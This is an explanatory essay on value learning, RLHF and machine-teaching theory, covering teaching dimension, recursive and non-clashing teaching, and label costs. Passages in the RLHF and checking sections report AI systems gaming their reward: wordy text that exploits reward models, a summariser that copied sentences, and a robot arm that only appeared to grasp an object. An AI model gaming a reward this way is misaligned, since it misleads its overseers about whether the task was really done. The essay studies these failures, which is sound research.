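# How far deliberate teaching can reduce the human feedback that value learning needs

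## Value learning and where human time goes

Value learning means inferring what people want from their feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for what makes a reply helpful or a letter tactful, the way a programmer can write down the rule for winning at chess. Researchers instead ask people to judge examples and train a model to find the pattern behind the judgements. Each judgement takes time, and how much time the task requires is an open question.

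For example, a tenant asks a chatbot for a message telling her landlord that she is moving out early. The model drafts two replies, a curt two-line notice and a longer one that mentions the notice period in the lease. She prefers the longer one, and the model has to learn enough from that choice to predict what she will prefer next time.

She could teach it by writing the message herself (a demonstration), picking B over A (a comparison), adding the missing line about the notice period to A (a correction), or giving written feedback such as "always mention the notice period, and don't apologise." A demonstration and a correction may both end in a good message, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates them by their starting point. A demonstration stands on its own as an example of the best behaviour, while a correction only has to improve on a particular flawed attempt.

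*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) fits all of these into one model. The learner treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that she is more likely to choose options with a higher reward. The reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, and here it represents what she wants. In a comparison, the options are the two replies she is shown. In a demonstration, they are all the messages she might have written, and in written feedback, all the instructions she might have given. The learner then gives more weight to reward functions that make her choice likely. The options are known only in a comparison. In the other cases the learner has to assume what they were, and it infers a bad reward function if the assumption is wrong.

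The kind of feedback that teaches most depends on how much feedback there is. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in two and rules out one side. In Jeon and colleagues' small navigation example, a single demonstration ruled out more than that, because it ranks one behaviour above many alternatives at once. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that all comparisons taken together narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections can. Comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including those that begin from different situations, which demonstrations and corrections cannot rank.

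### From choices to behaviour

The standard way to train a language model on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which gave the model a reasonable first draft of the behaviour. After that the procedure has four steps:

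1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each reply a score, with the chosen replies scoring higher.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces replies with higher scores.

Developers can then sample new replies from the improved model and go round again.

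The third step needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, the probability that the person picks B is

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives B a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding five to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey.

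After step 2, the tenant is no longer needed. The reward model supplies the feedback during all the trial and error that follows, which is how RLHF gets a lot of training out of a little human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

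The reward model is an imperfect stand-in, though, and step 4 searches for the replies it scores highest, including those it scores too high. Liu and colleagues describe the usual symptoms of this "reward hacking": repetitive, wordy or overdone text that the reward model scores highly but that irritates people. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its behaviour before step 4. The penalty limits the damage but gives the reward model no new information about what the tenant wants.

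### What one comparison can tell

A choice between two replies has two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. It carries less when people make mistakes. Suppose that the person picks the wrong reply with probability h. Then an answer carries at most 1 − H(h) bits, where H is the binary entropy,

H(h) = −h log₂ h − (1 − h) log₂(1 − h)

This quantity measures how much uncertainty the mistakes add back. To see how that affects human effort, suppose the learner has narrowed the tenant's wishes to a million equally likely rules. Identifying the right one takes about 20 bits of information.

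| Chance of a wrong answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers to find one rule in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 168 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is a loose lower bound, because it assumes that every question splits the remaining candidates perfectly. In the first row, where people never err, twenty answers would be enough to identify one candidate out of a million. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the minimum number of answers by more than four.

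Real error rates are hard to measure because nobody has the correct answers to check against, so researchers measure how often labelers agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each pair of replies has one right answer, and labelers miss it independently and equally often, that agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, at which each answer provides 0.36 bits of information. The error rate also varies with the difficulty of the pairs. In the summaries project, agreement ranged from about 65% on hard pairs to 85% on easy ones.

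Whether a question has one right answer, and so what the 72.6% means, depends on the labeler's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. A labeler may be extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case a wrong answer is one the designers would reject. She may be giving evidence about some fact, in which case a wrong answer is one that doesn't match the fact. Or she may have authority of her own as a representative of the public, in which case an unusual vote is not an error.

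An answer also provides little information if the learner could have predicted it. If the model already gives B a 95% chance of winning, even a flawless answer carries only 0.29 bits on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people answer most reliably when the gap in reward between the replies is large, but a large gap also makes the answer easy to predict. Liu and colleagues show that the most informative comparisons pair replies that differ a lot in their features but that the reward model rates about equally likely to win.

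Richer answer formats help less than one might hope. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart, argues that ties from a "no preference" button can only lower the information per judgement about which model is better. Some projects collect ratings on an eight-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", but according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they often reduce these to a binary signal before training the reward model.

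### Labels, hours, expertise and checking

In papers, a saving in "human feedback" usually means fewer labels, where a label is one judgement attached to one item. Labels are the easiest part of human effort to count. The backflip took about 900, while the summaries project released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. But these counts don't measure how much time people spent.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset, each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators took under a minute to compare short chat replies and about five minutes more to explain a choice aloud. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured 419 seconds per choice for long answers based on a source document. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan,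 Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour for each comparison of finished work, such as reports and slide decks. At those rates, 60,000 comparisons would take about 1,000 hours for the short chat replies, 7,000 hours for the long answers, and thirty working years for the professional work.

Most of that time probably goes on reading. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick the reasons, on top of making the choice, and the total rose only from 419 to 455 seconds. Once someone has read two long answers closely enough to choose between them, she has already done most of the work, and a bare choice throws most of it away. The professional comparisons make the point more harshly. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, which by the same rough conversion as before comes to a third of a bit for an hour's work. (They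 also wrote detailed justifications, which hold a great deal more than the verdict.)

Annotators' hours differ in price and availability. The Skywork comparisons cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, so a legal comparison that took an hour could cost several hundred times as much as the most expensive Skywork label. Even buyers who can pay may have to wait, since Lambert says that they have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. A method that halves the number of labels but needs a specialist for each one may save nothing.

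When people count the human time that value learning needs, they most often leave out checking. Somebody has to find out whether the trained model does what its designers intended, and the labels alone can't show that. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarising model trained on 60,000 human labels. The researchers had asked the labelers to ensure accuracy. The labelers favoured sentences copied straight from the source, which are accurate, so the model learned what they rewarded, which was copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on the same project, acknowledges that when the same labelers judge the finished model, a good score shows that it matches their preferences but not whether they were rewarding the right thing.

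A similar problem occurred in the 2017 work, where a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. Someone had to notice the problem before the researchers could fix it, which they did by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

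Because Stiennon and colleagues had seen the copying problem, they trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often labelers agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. A count of labels leaves out all of this work.

### What would make human time a hard bottleneck

Human time is a hard bottleneck here if value learning needs a minimum of human input that no choice of examples or substitute source can remove. High cost alone doesn't make it one, because prices fall and methods improve.

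The million candidate rules show how the two parts of that definition work. Well-chosen questions bring the number of answers down towards the floor in the table, but not below it. A substitute source, such as the text that a pretrained model has already read, lowers the floor itself by ruling out candidates before anyone asks the tenant anything. Suppose that it rules out all but two: she wants either a blunt message or an apologetic one, and nothing else available to the model bears on which. Then one bit has to come from her. That would be a hard bottleneck, and a tiny one. Whether the minimum for real systems is closer to one bit or to thousands of expert hours depends on how far each of the following ways of saving can go:

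- Choosing the examples: a teacher who knows the target picks the smallest set that identifies it, whose size for the hardest target is the "teaching dimension".
- Mutual modelling: the learner also draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of that example over others.
- Ordering: the learner meets the same examples in a deliberate sequence, usually from easy to hard.
- Letting the learner ask: Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, matched 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, using a reward model to simulate the human.
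- Relying on pretraining: the model already knows a good deal about what people value, and feedback only has to select from it.
- Explaining: a person writes down a reason or a principle that covers many cases at once.
- Substituting an AI judge: another model makes the comparisons, a variant known as RLAIF.

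## The smallest set of examples that identifies a target

Suppose the tenant already knows exactly which messages she likes and picks the examples the chatbot learns from. Around 1990, two pairs of researchers independently worked out a way to measure how few examples such a teacher needs. Their setting has a collection of items and a class of candidate rules, each of which answers yes or no for every item. One rule is the target. The learner starts with the whole class and eliminates every rule that gets an example wrong. A teaching set is a set of correctly labelled examples that leaves only the target.

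Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called such a set a "key". The name that stuck comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, who defined the teaching dimension of a class C as

TD(C) = the maximum, over all targets c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

The teacher picks the best examples for each target, and the hardest target sets the figure for the whole class.

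A teaching set has to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with the examples, however it picks. Goldman and Kearns required this so that the teacher and learner couldn't cheat by numbering the rules and items beforehand and agreeing that item 7, whatever its label, means rule 7. With such a code, one example would be enough for any target, but someone would first have to list everything a person might want.

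### A threshold on a line

The simplest case is a rule with a single cut-off. Suppose messages run from 0 (curt) to 1 (gushing), and the tenant finds everything above some point too gushing. The learner has to locate that point to within 0.001. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to find it.

With random examples, it takes about 1,000 labels to locate the cut-off to within about 0.001. A thousand random messages lie about 0.001 apart on average, and the learner can only narrow the cut-off to the gap between the highest accepted message and the lowest rejected one. The labels on those two messages would have been enough, but nobody could have known in advance that the other 998 were unnecessary.

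A learner that chooses its own questions needs about 10. It asks about the message at 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten halvings shrink the interval to 1/1,024.

A teacher needs two examples. If the tenant knows her cut-off is 0.62, she can label a message at 0.6196 as fine and one at 0.6204 as too much. Any cut-off that agrees with both labels is within 0.001 of hers.

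| Error allowed | Random examples (roughly) | Questions from the learner | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

Two yes-or-no labels are enough in the last column because the positions of the examples also carry information. The labels carry at most two bits, and picking out one interval in a thousand takes about ten. When the learner asks the questions, it chooses the items and the person supplies only the labels. A teacher supplies both, and the position 0.6196 alone nearly identifies the interval.

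So the two examples save her effort only if she can go straight to the boundary. If she has to find it by trying out messages on herself, the fastest way is the same ten-step search, done in her head. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) note in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* that teaching is much easier with a picture of the items laid out along a line than with an unsorted list of numbers, but nobody has such a picture for the tactfulness of letters.

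### A rule with several conditions

Most rules that people care about combine several features. Cakmak and Thomaz used objects made of a top and a bottom piece, each with a shape, a colour and a size, which makes six features with two values each. A rule can require either value of a feature or ignore it, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Their example was HOUSE, an object with a pink triangle on top and a square below, where nothing else matters. Five examples teach it:

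1. The teacher shows one house. Every feature now either has to be as shown or doesn't matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules.
2. She shows a second house that differs from the first in all three features that don't matter. That leaves 8.
3. She shows three objects that aren't houses, each of which spoils one required feature. The number of rules falls to 4, then 2, then 1.

In general, a rule with r required features takes r + 2 examples, and with six features in total it never takes more than 7. Random examples are much less efficient. Cakmak and Thomaz calculate that 96 of them give a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time. A learner that asks its own questions needs between 10 and 64 examples, because each "no" may rule out very little until it gets its first "yes".

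Learning by asking questions can never take fewer examples than the teaching dimension, because, as Goldman and Kearns point out, any questions that identify the target form a teaching set together with their answers. But it can come close. If someone shows the learner a single house, it can change one feature at a time and finish in 6 questions, for a total of 7 examples. The teacher's remaining advantage is step 2, where she changes all the irrelevant features at once. If a learner tried that and the answer was "no", it couldn't tell which change was responsible.

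People don't teach this way without help. Cakmak and Thomaz had ten people in each condition teach such rules to a virtual agent. The participants' examples were much better than random ones but fell short of the best sequence, even when participants had instructions for producing it. Most of them lost track of which features they had already varied in step 3.

### When teaching takes every example

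A teacher easily beats random examples for thresholds and houses, but not for every class of rules. The usual measure for random examples is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of items that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The number of random examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it. The VC dimension of thresholds is 1, because a cut-off can put any single message on either side but can't reject the plainer of two messages while accepting the more gushing one.

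Suppose there are n items and n + 1 rules: "only item 1", "only item 2" and so on up to "only item n", plus "none of them". The VC dimension is again 1, since no rule labels more than one item "yes". A teacher can identify "only item 7" with one example, item 7 labeled "yes", but needs all n items to identify "none of them". Each "no" label rules out only one rival, so if the teacher leaves out item 12, "only item 12" is still possible. Goldman and Kearns show that no set of n + 1 rules can require more than n examples, because a teacher never needs more than one example per rival.

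"None of them" has the same form as "never do this". Suppose that the chatbot must never reveal the tenant's new address. Each rival rule adds a single exception. One allows it if the person asking claims to be a courier, another if they claim to be her brother, and another if they claim to be the police. A transcript in which the chatbot rightly refuses the courier doesn't rule out the exception for the brother. If the learner considers every such exception possible, the teacher has to rule out each one separately.

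Shinohara and Miyano built a similar class out of strings of zeros and ones. For strings of up to 20 digits, the hardest rule takes 2²¹ − 2 examples, over two million. They inferred that natural examples are more valuable for this class than any that a teacher could select. That seems a little unfair to the teacher, because a learner with random examples only has to be right nearly all the time, while a teaching set has to determine the answer in every case. If a million situations are equally common, a learner that wrongly believes in one exception makes one error in a million cases. It could reach that accuracy with no examples, so the million examples only remove the last error. Nobody would bother to do that for the style of a letter, but it may be essential for a prohibition, since someone may go looking for the exception.

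The high figure also depends on having "none of them" in the class. Without that rule, the teaching dimension falls from n to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension takes its largest possible value, removing a single rule reduces it to 1. They suggest teaching a neighbouring rule and then listing the differences. To teach "none of them", the teacher would first teach "only item 7" and then add "and not item 7 either". That takes two steps instead of n, but the learner has to understand the second step as an amendment, because a learner that only eliminates rules would see a contradiction. Later definitions, such as recursive and non-clashing teaching, instead change what the learner may assume about how the teacher picks examples. Liu and Li (2026) prove in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* that, for finite classes, non-clashing teaching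 never needs more examples than the VC dimension.

The number of examples a teacher needs can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which each rule accepts one item that no other rule accepts, and its labels on ten further items encode the rule's number in binary. With 1,024 rules the VC dimension is 10, but the teacher needs to show only the one item unique to the target rule. How hard a class is to learn from random examples is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to teach.

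### Learners that fit a model

Real learners adjust numerical weights until the model fits the data, so they end up with a single rule rather than a list of every rule that fits. This can make teaching easier. On a continuous line, no finite set of examples teaches an exact cut-off to a learner that keeps every consistent rule, because some gap always remains between the nearest yes and the nearest no. A support vector machine (SVM) puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, which in one dimension means the midpoint of that gap. Two examples, one yes and one no, equally far from 0.62 on either side, therefore teach it a cut-off of exactly 0.62.

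The same method works in any number of dimensions. To teach an SVM a flat boundary, or hyperplane, the teacher shows two points that are mirror images of each other across it. The VC dimension of hyperplanes in d dimensions is d + 1, so the number of random examples needed grows with each added feature, while the teacher still needs only two. Some targets take more examples to teach. Zhu and colleagues also consider a learner that estimates a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution from the mean and covariance of its data. Teaching it takes d + 1 points, arranged as the corners of a d-dimensional tetrahedron, because with fewer the estimated distribution would be flat in at least one direction. In 100 dimensions, those 101 points determine the 5,150 separate numbers that make up the mean and covariance.

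Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out the smallest number of examples a teacher needs for three common methods that score an item by a weighted sum of its features. Ridge regression predicts a number, logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes, and an SVM draws a boundary. All three minimise their errors on the examples plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², that pulls the weights w towards zero. The table gives the minimum for each method, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and an offset is a constant added to the score, which lets the boundary lie away from the origin.

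| Learner | Exact weights, no offset | Exact weights, with offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | does not apply | does not apply |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖w‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/0.557⌉ | 1 | 2 |

(With an offset, the exact-weight figures for the SVM and logistic regression may be one too high because of rounding.)

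In the table, the penalty raises the number of examples needed, and the number of features has no effect. Suppose the target is a single weight of 3, with λ = 1. The honest example x = 1, y = 3 would give an estimate of only 1.5, because the penalty shrinks the weight. A teacher who knows this gives the label 6 instead, and the learner's estimate is 3. Ridge regression therefore needs only one example, because the teacher can exaggerate the label. A yes-or-no label can't be exaggerated, so each example can offset only a limited amount of the penalty, and the teacher has to repeat it. With λ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 10, an SVM without an offset needs 10 examples and logistic regression needs 36. Liu and Zhu's teaching sets for these two learners consist of identical copies of one example, so they would take a person no longer to prepare than a single example.

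RLHF uses a version of logistic regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression without an offset, in which the "item" is the difference in features between the two replies. The table therefore implies that one comparison can teach the tenant's whole ranking of messages. But the two replies would have to differ on each feature in proportion to how much she cares about it. If she cares twice as much about the notice period as about brevity, the winning reply has to beat the other by twice as much on the notice period as on brevity. She would have to know her own weights as numbers and be able to write replies to match. The learner would interpret any ordinary comparison the same way, and infer that she cares about each feature in proportion to how much those two replies happened to differ on it.

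### Finding the smallest set

Zhu and colleagues put all of these cases into one optimisation problem. The teacher looks for a training set D that solves

minimise TeachingCost(D)

subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = Learner(D)

Here θ̂ is the model the learner gets by training on D. The risk measures how far that model is from what the teacher wants, and ε is the largest risk she will accept. The optimization is nested, because to evaluate any candidate D the teacher has to work out which model the learner would get from it. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if the target is the only hypothesis consistent with D and infinite otherwise.

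A teaching set could be measured in minutes of reading or dollars per judgement rather than by the number of examples, and the best set might then contain twenty short replies instead of two long legal documents. The risk can also be the model's error rate on a test, which doesn't require anyone to write the target down.

Finding the smallest set is hard even in the basic yes-or-no setting. Each example rules out some of the rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the same as set cover, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Two other researchers have used it to choose examples for teaching reward functions. A simple approximation is to keep picking whichever example rules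 out the most remaining rivals. Both pairs of researchers note that the resulting set is larger than the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. For a million rivals that factor is about 15, so the approximation could use thirty examples where two would be enough.

This difficulty adds more computer time than human time. But a person still has to supply the correct label for every item the search might pick, and with a large pool of candidates that may be far more labelling than the teaching set saves.

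### What the small numbers assume

The teacher in these results knows which rules the learner is considering. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a teacher who doesn't know this may need many more examples. In the paper's example, every item has k features, which are all positive if the right answer is yes and all negative if it is no. The learner draws a threshold on just one feature. If the teacher knew which one, she could show only the two items nearest to zero on that feature. But she doesn't know, and a different pair is nearest on each feature. If she leaves any item out, a learner that uses the corresponding feature may get that item wrong. She therefore has to show all 2k items, so with 500 features she needs 1,000 examples instead of two.

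Quizzing the learner recovers much of the loss. In Dasgupta and colleagues' procedure, the teacher inspects the learner's current answers and gives new examples where it keeps going wrong. For 1,000 items, 1,000 rules and a true minimum of two examples, their bound works out at about 230 examples on average, for a 95% guarantee of success. That is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be needed in practice. But the teacher has to check the learner's answers on every item in the pool, round after round. A human teacher whose values nobody has written down would have to judge all 1,000 items to do this. The paper recommends the method more for teaching machines than for teaching people.

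The teacher also has to know how the learner turns examples into a model. In ridge regression, the exaggerated label depends on λ. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher wants to teach a weight of 1, assumes that λ is 1 and picks x = 1, y = 2. If λ is really 2, the learner gets a weight of 2/3. When the teacher is unsure of λ, no finite set of examples can guarantee the exact target. Nobody has a formula like this for a large neural network, so a teacher would have to find out by experiment how her examples affect what it learns.

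Another assumption is that the learner applies rules correctly. A language model that learns from examples in its prompt can misjudge whether a rule fits an example, and if it rejects the right rule by mistake, a strict learner never reconsiders it. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to a minimum. The possible rules were "multiple of 5" and the same for 7, 11, 13 and 17. They first measured how often the model misjudged whether each number from 1 to 1,000 fit each rule. Then they tried to teach it a rule with a single number that fits only that rule, which in theory is always enough. When they used numbers that the model rarely misjudged, it picked the wrong rule less than 10% of the time and often never. When they chose numbers without regard to its mistakes,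 the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes reached 100%.

Telle and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model, because stronger ones hardly ever make mistakes on divisibility. But it is much harder to check whether a message is tactful than whether 91 is a multiple of 7, so mistakes may well return, even with stronger models, for the rules that value learning is about. The remedy is a learner that scores each rule by how well it fits the examples, instead of eliminating it after one mismatch. This learner also needs a larger teaching set, which must grow as the error rate rises.

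Finally, the teacher knows the target, but she may not be able to pass it on directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rocks but can't copy the boundary from her head into a student's, so she picks out rocks to show. They add that someone may know the right answer in every case without being able to state the rule, which is probably the tenant's position. She can judge any message she is shown, but to build the two-example teaching set she also has to find the messages where her judgement only just changes. Even people who know exactly where the boundary is don't seem to choose such examples unprompted. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, had people teach a robot a simple threshold and saw three strategies. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, reports that none of the teachers started at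 the boundary.

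## Teachers and learners that model each other

Suppose the tenant shows the chatbot one message, says it's fine, and stops. A learner that only eliminates rules keeps every rule that accepts this message. But the chatbot could infer that she would have shown it a warmer message if she were happy with one. Her choice of message and her decision to stop then count as evidence too. A learner that reasons this way can need far fewer examples, as long as the teacher knows how it reasons.

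### Learners with a default

Prohibitions are the clearest case. With n items and the rules "only item 1" to "only item n" plus "none of them", an ordinary teacher needs all n examples for "none of them". Zilles and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2011. In their model, recursive teaching, the teacher and the learner both sort the rules in advance:

1. Find the rules that take the fewest examples to single out, and give each its smallest teaching set.
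2. Remove those rules from the class.
3. Repeat with the rules that remain, until none is left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any rule needs in its round. Here, the first round covers "only item 7" and the other single-item rules, which need one example each. "None of them" is then the only rule left and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is n. A learner that sees no examples can infer "none of them", because the teacher would have shown it item 7 if the target were "only item 7", and likewise for every other item.

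A chatbot with this convention assumes that "never reveal the address" has no exceptions until someone shows it one. If the rule may have several exceptions, the chatbot can assume the fewest that fit the examples it has seen. The tenant then has to show only the exceptions she wants, so three exceptions take three examples, whether there are ten possible situations or a million. Most people probably expect a prohibition to work this way. But someone had to give the chatbot that default. With the opposite default, where everything is allowed until someone shows otherwise, the tenant would have to list every refusal again.

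*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea of a default to a full ranking. The learner picks the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples, so the teacher only has to rule out rivals that the learner doesn't rank below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest target needs under the best possible ranking. For finite classes, it equals the recursive teaching dimension.

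Infinite classes, such as the possible cut-offs on a continuous line, are different. A learner that only eliminates rules can't identify the exact cut-off from finitely many examples, but one that picks the strictest cut-off that fits needs only one example, the most gushing message the tenant would still accept. Recursive teaching can't begin here, because its first round needs a rule that finitely many examples can single out, and this class has none.

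The gap between the recursive and preference-based dimensions matters for comparisons. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison shows which side of a flat boundary through the origin the difference between two replies lies on. Gao and colleagues call rules that classify differences this way homogeneous halfspaces. With d features, their recursive dimension is d + 1, or 101 examples for 100 features, while their preference-based dimension is two examples for any number of features.

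The learner considers weight vectors of equal length and ranks them higher the larger their last weight is in absolute value. The first example gives the learner the sign of that weight. The teacher then chooses a second example that only just fits the target and rules out every vector with a larger last weight. The learner picks the highest-ranked vector that fits both examples, which is exactly the target.

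No tenant would guess that convention. The support vector machine's rule of choosing the widest margin is more natural, but under either convention the teacher has to build an example that encodes all of her weights exactly.

### Secret codes

Once a learner draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, the examples can become a code. Researchers call this collusion, and the extreme case is the numbering in which item 7 means rule 7. They have no agreed definition, but most use a test that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. If the learner names the right rule after seeing the teacher's examples, it must still name that rule after seeing any further true examples. The numbering fails because adding a true label for item 12 leaves it unclear whether the learner should decode 7 or 12. A learner that chooses by ranking the rules passes, because further true examples can only eliminate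 competing rules.

Non-clashing teaching, which Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles introduced in 2019, needs the fewest examples of any kind of teaching that passes the test. Its only condition is that, for any two rules, the teaching set for at least one must contradict the other rule. To see why the test requires this, suppose that two rules each fit both teaching sets, and that the learner sees both sets together. The second rule's set only adds true information about the first rule, so the learner must name the first rule. By the same argument it must name the second, and it can't name both.

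Two messages, A and B, are enough to show the gain. The tenant may like both, one or neither, which makes four rules. Any single label fits two of them, so a learner with a ranking needs two examples in the worst case. Non-clashing teaching needs one:

- "A is fine" means that both are fine.
- "B is not fine" means that only A is fine.
- "A is not fine" means that neither is fine.
- "B is fine" means that only B is fine.

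The learner has to prefer "both" to "only A", "only A" to "neither", "neither" to "only B", and "only B" to "both". These preferences are circular, so no ranking could produce them. The scheme passes the test, but it still looks a lot like a code, because a person who says that A is fine doesn't normally mean that B is fine too.

The test also excludes some learners that seem natural, such as those that expect every example to matter and can therefore be misled by extra information, even when it is true. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, compare such a learner to a student who has to prove a theorem from three premises. If her proof uses only two of them, she may start to doubt it, because she assumes that the teacher gave her the third for a reason.

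They illustrate this with a class of 16 rules. Three shared items can be labeled in eight ways, and each way has a plain rule and a variant that also accepts one extra item of its own. To single out a plain rule, an ordinary teacher has to label the three shared items and then show that the variant's extra item is rejected, which takes four examples. A learner that expects only important examples needs just the last one. Fifteen rules reject that item, but the teacher would have a reason to mention it for only one of them. If someone also correctly labels another variant's extra item as rejected, the learner can't tell which label mattered, so it fails the test.

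| How the learner interprets examples | "Only item i" or "none", n items | Messages A and B | The 16 rules | Flat boundary through the origin, d features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every rule that fits | n | 2 | 4 | d + 1 |
| Follows the recursive order | 1 | 2 | 3 | d + 1 |
| Picks the highest-ranked rule that fits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Follows the best convention that passes the test | 1 | 1 | 2 | at most 2 |

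### How few examples could ever be enough

Non-clashing teaching sets must all differ, because two rules with the same set would clash. There must therefore be at least as many possible teaching sets as there are targets. With N yes-or-no questions to choose from, the number of sets of k answered questions is

(N choose k) × 2ᵏ

Suppose there are a million possible yes-or-no questions and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible targets. If each example is a question with its answer, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁹ sets of five examples, which is too few to give each target its own set, and about 8.9 × 10³⁴ sets of six. The teacher therefore needs at least six examples. A learner that picks its own questions needs at least 100 answers, since each answer gives it at most one bit.

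Six answers carry at most six bits, so at least 94 of the 100 bits have to come from the teacher's choice of questions. Choosing six questions from a pool of a million can carry about 110 bits, which is enough. With a smaller pool, the teacher needs more examples, at least 12 for a pool of 1,000 questions and at least 24 for a pool of 100.

These figures are lower bounds, and a real class may need many more examples. Suppose there are 100 questions and every combination of answers is possible, so the tenant's answer to one question gives no information about the others. Reversing one answer in any rule gives another rule in the class. The two rules differ only on that question, so at least one of them must have it in its teaching set. Every question pairs up the rules in this way, so each question is in at least half of the teaching sets, and the average set has at least 50 examples. Fifty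 is also enough, because the teacher can group the questions in pairs and treat each pair like messages A and B. So if there is no pattern in what the tenant wants, the best convention saves half of the answers. Going from 100 answers to six is possible only if the rules have a lot of structure that both teacher and learner know.

Someone also has to work out the convention. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the best one is NP-hard when the teacher can use only examples labelled "yes". Even deciding whether two examples per rule are enough is NP-hard. A computer might still find the best convention for a small class of rules. But even with a convention worked out, the tenant would have to find her own rule among 2¹⁰⁰ entries to learn which six messages to show. If she could do that, she could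 give the chatbot the entry and skip the examples.

### Teaching and the VC dimension

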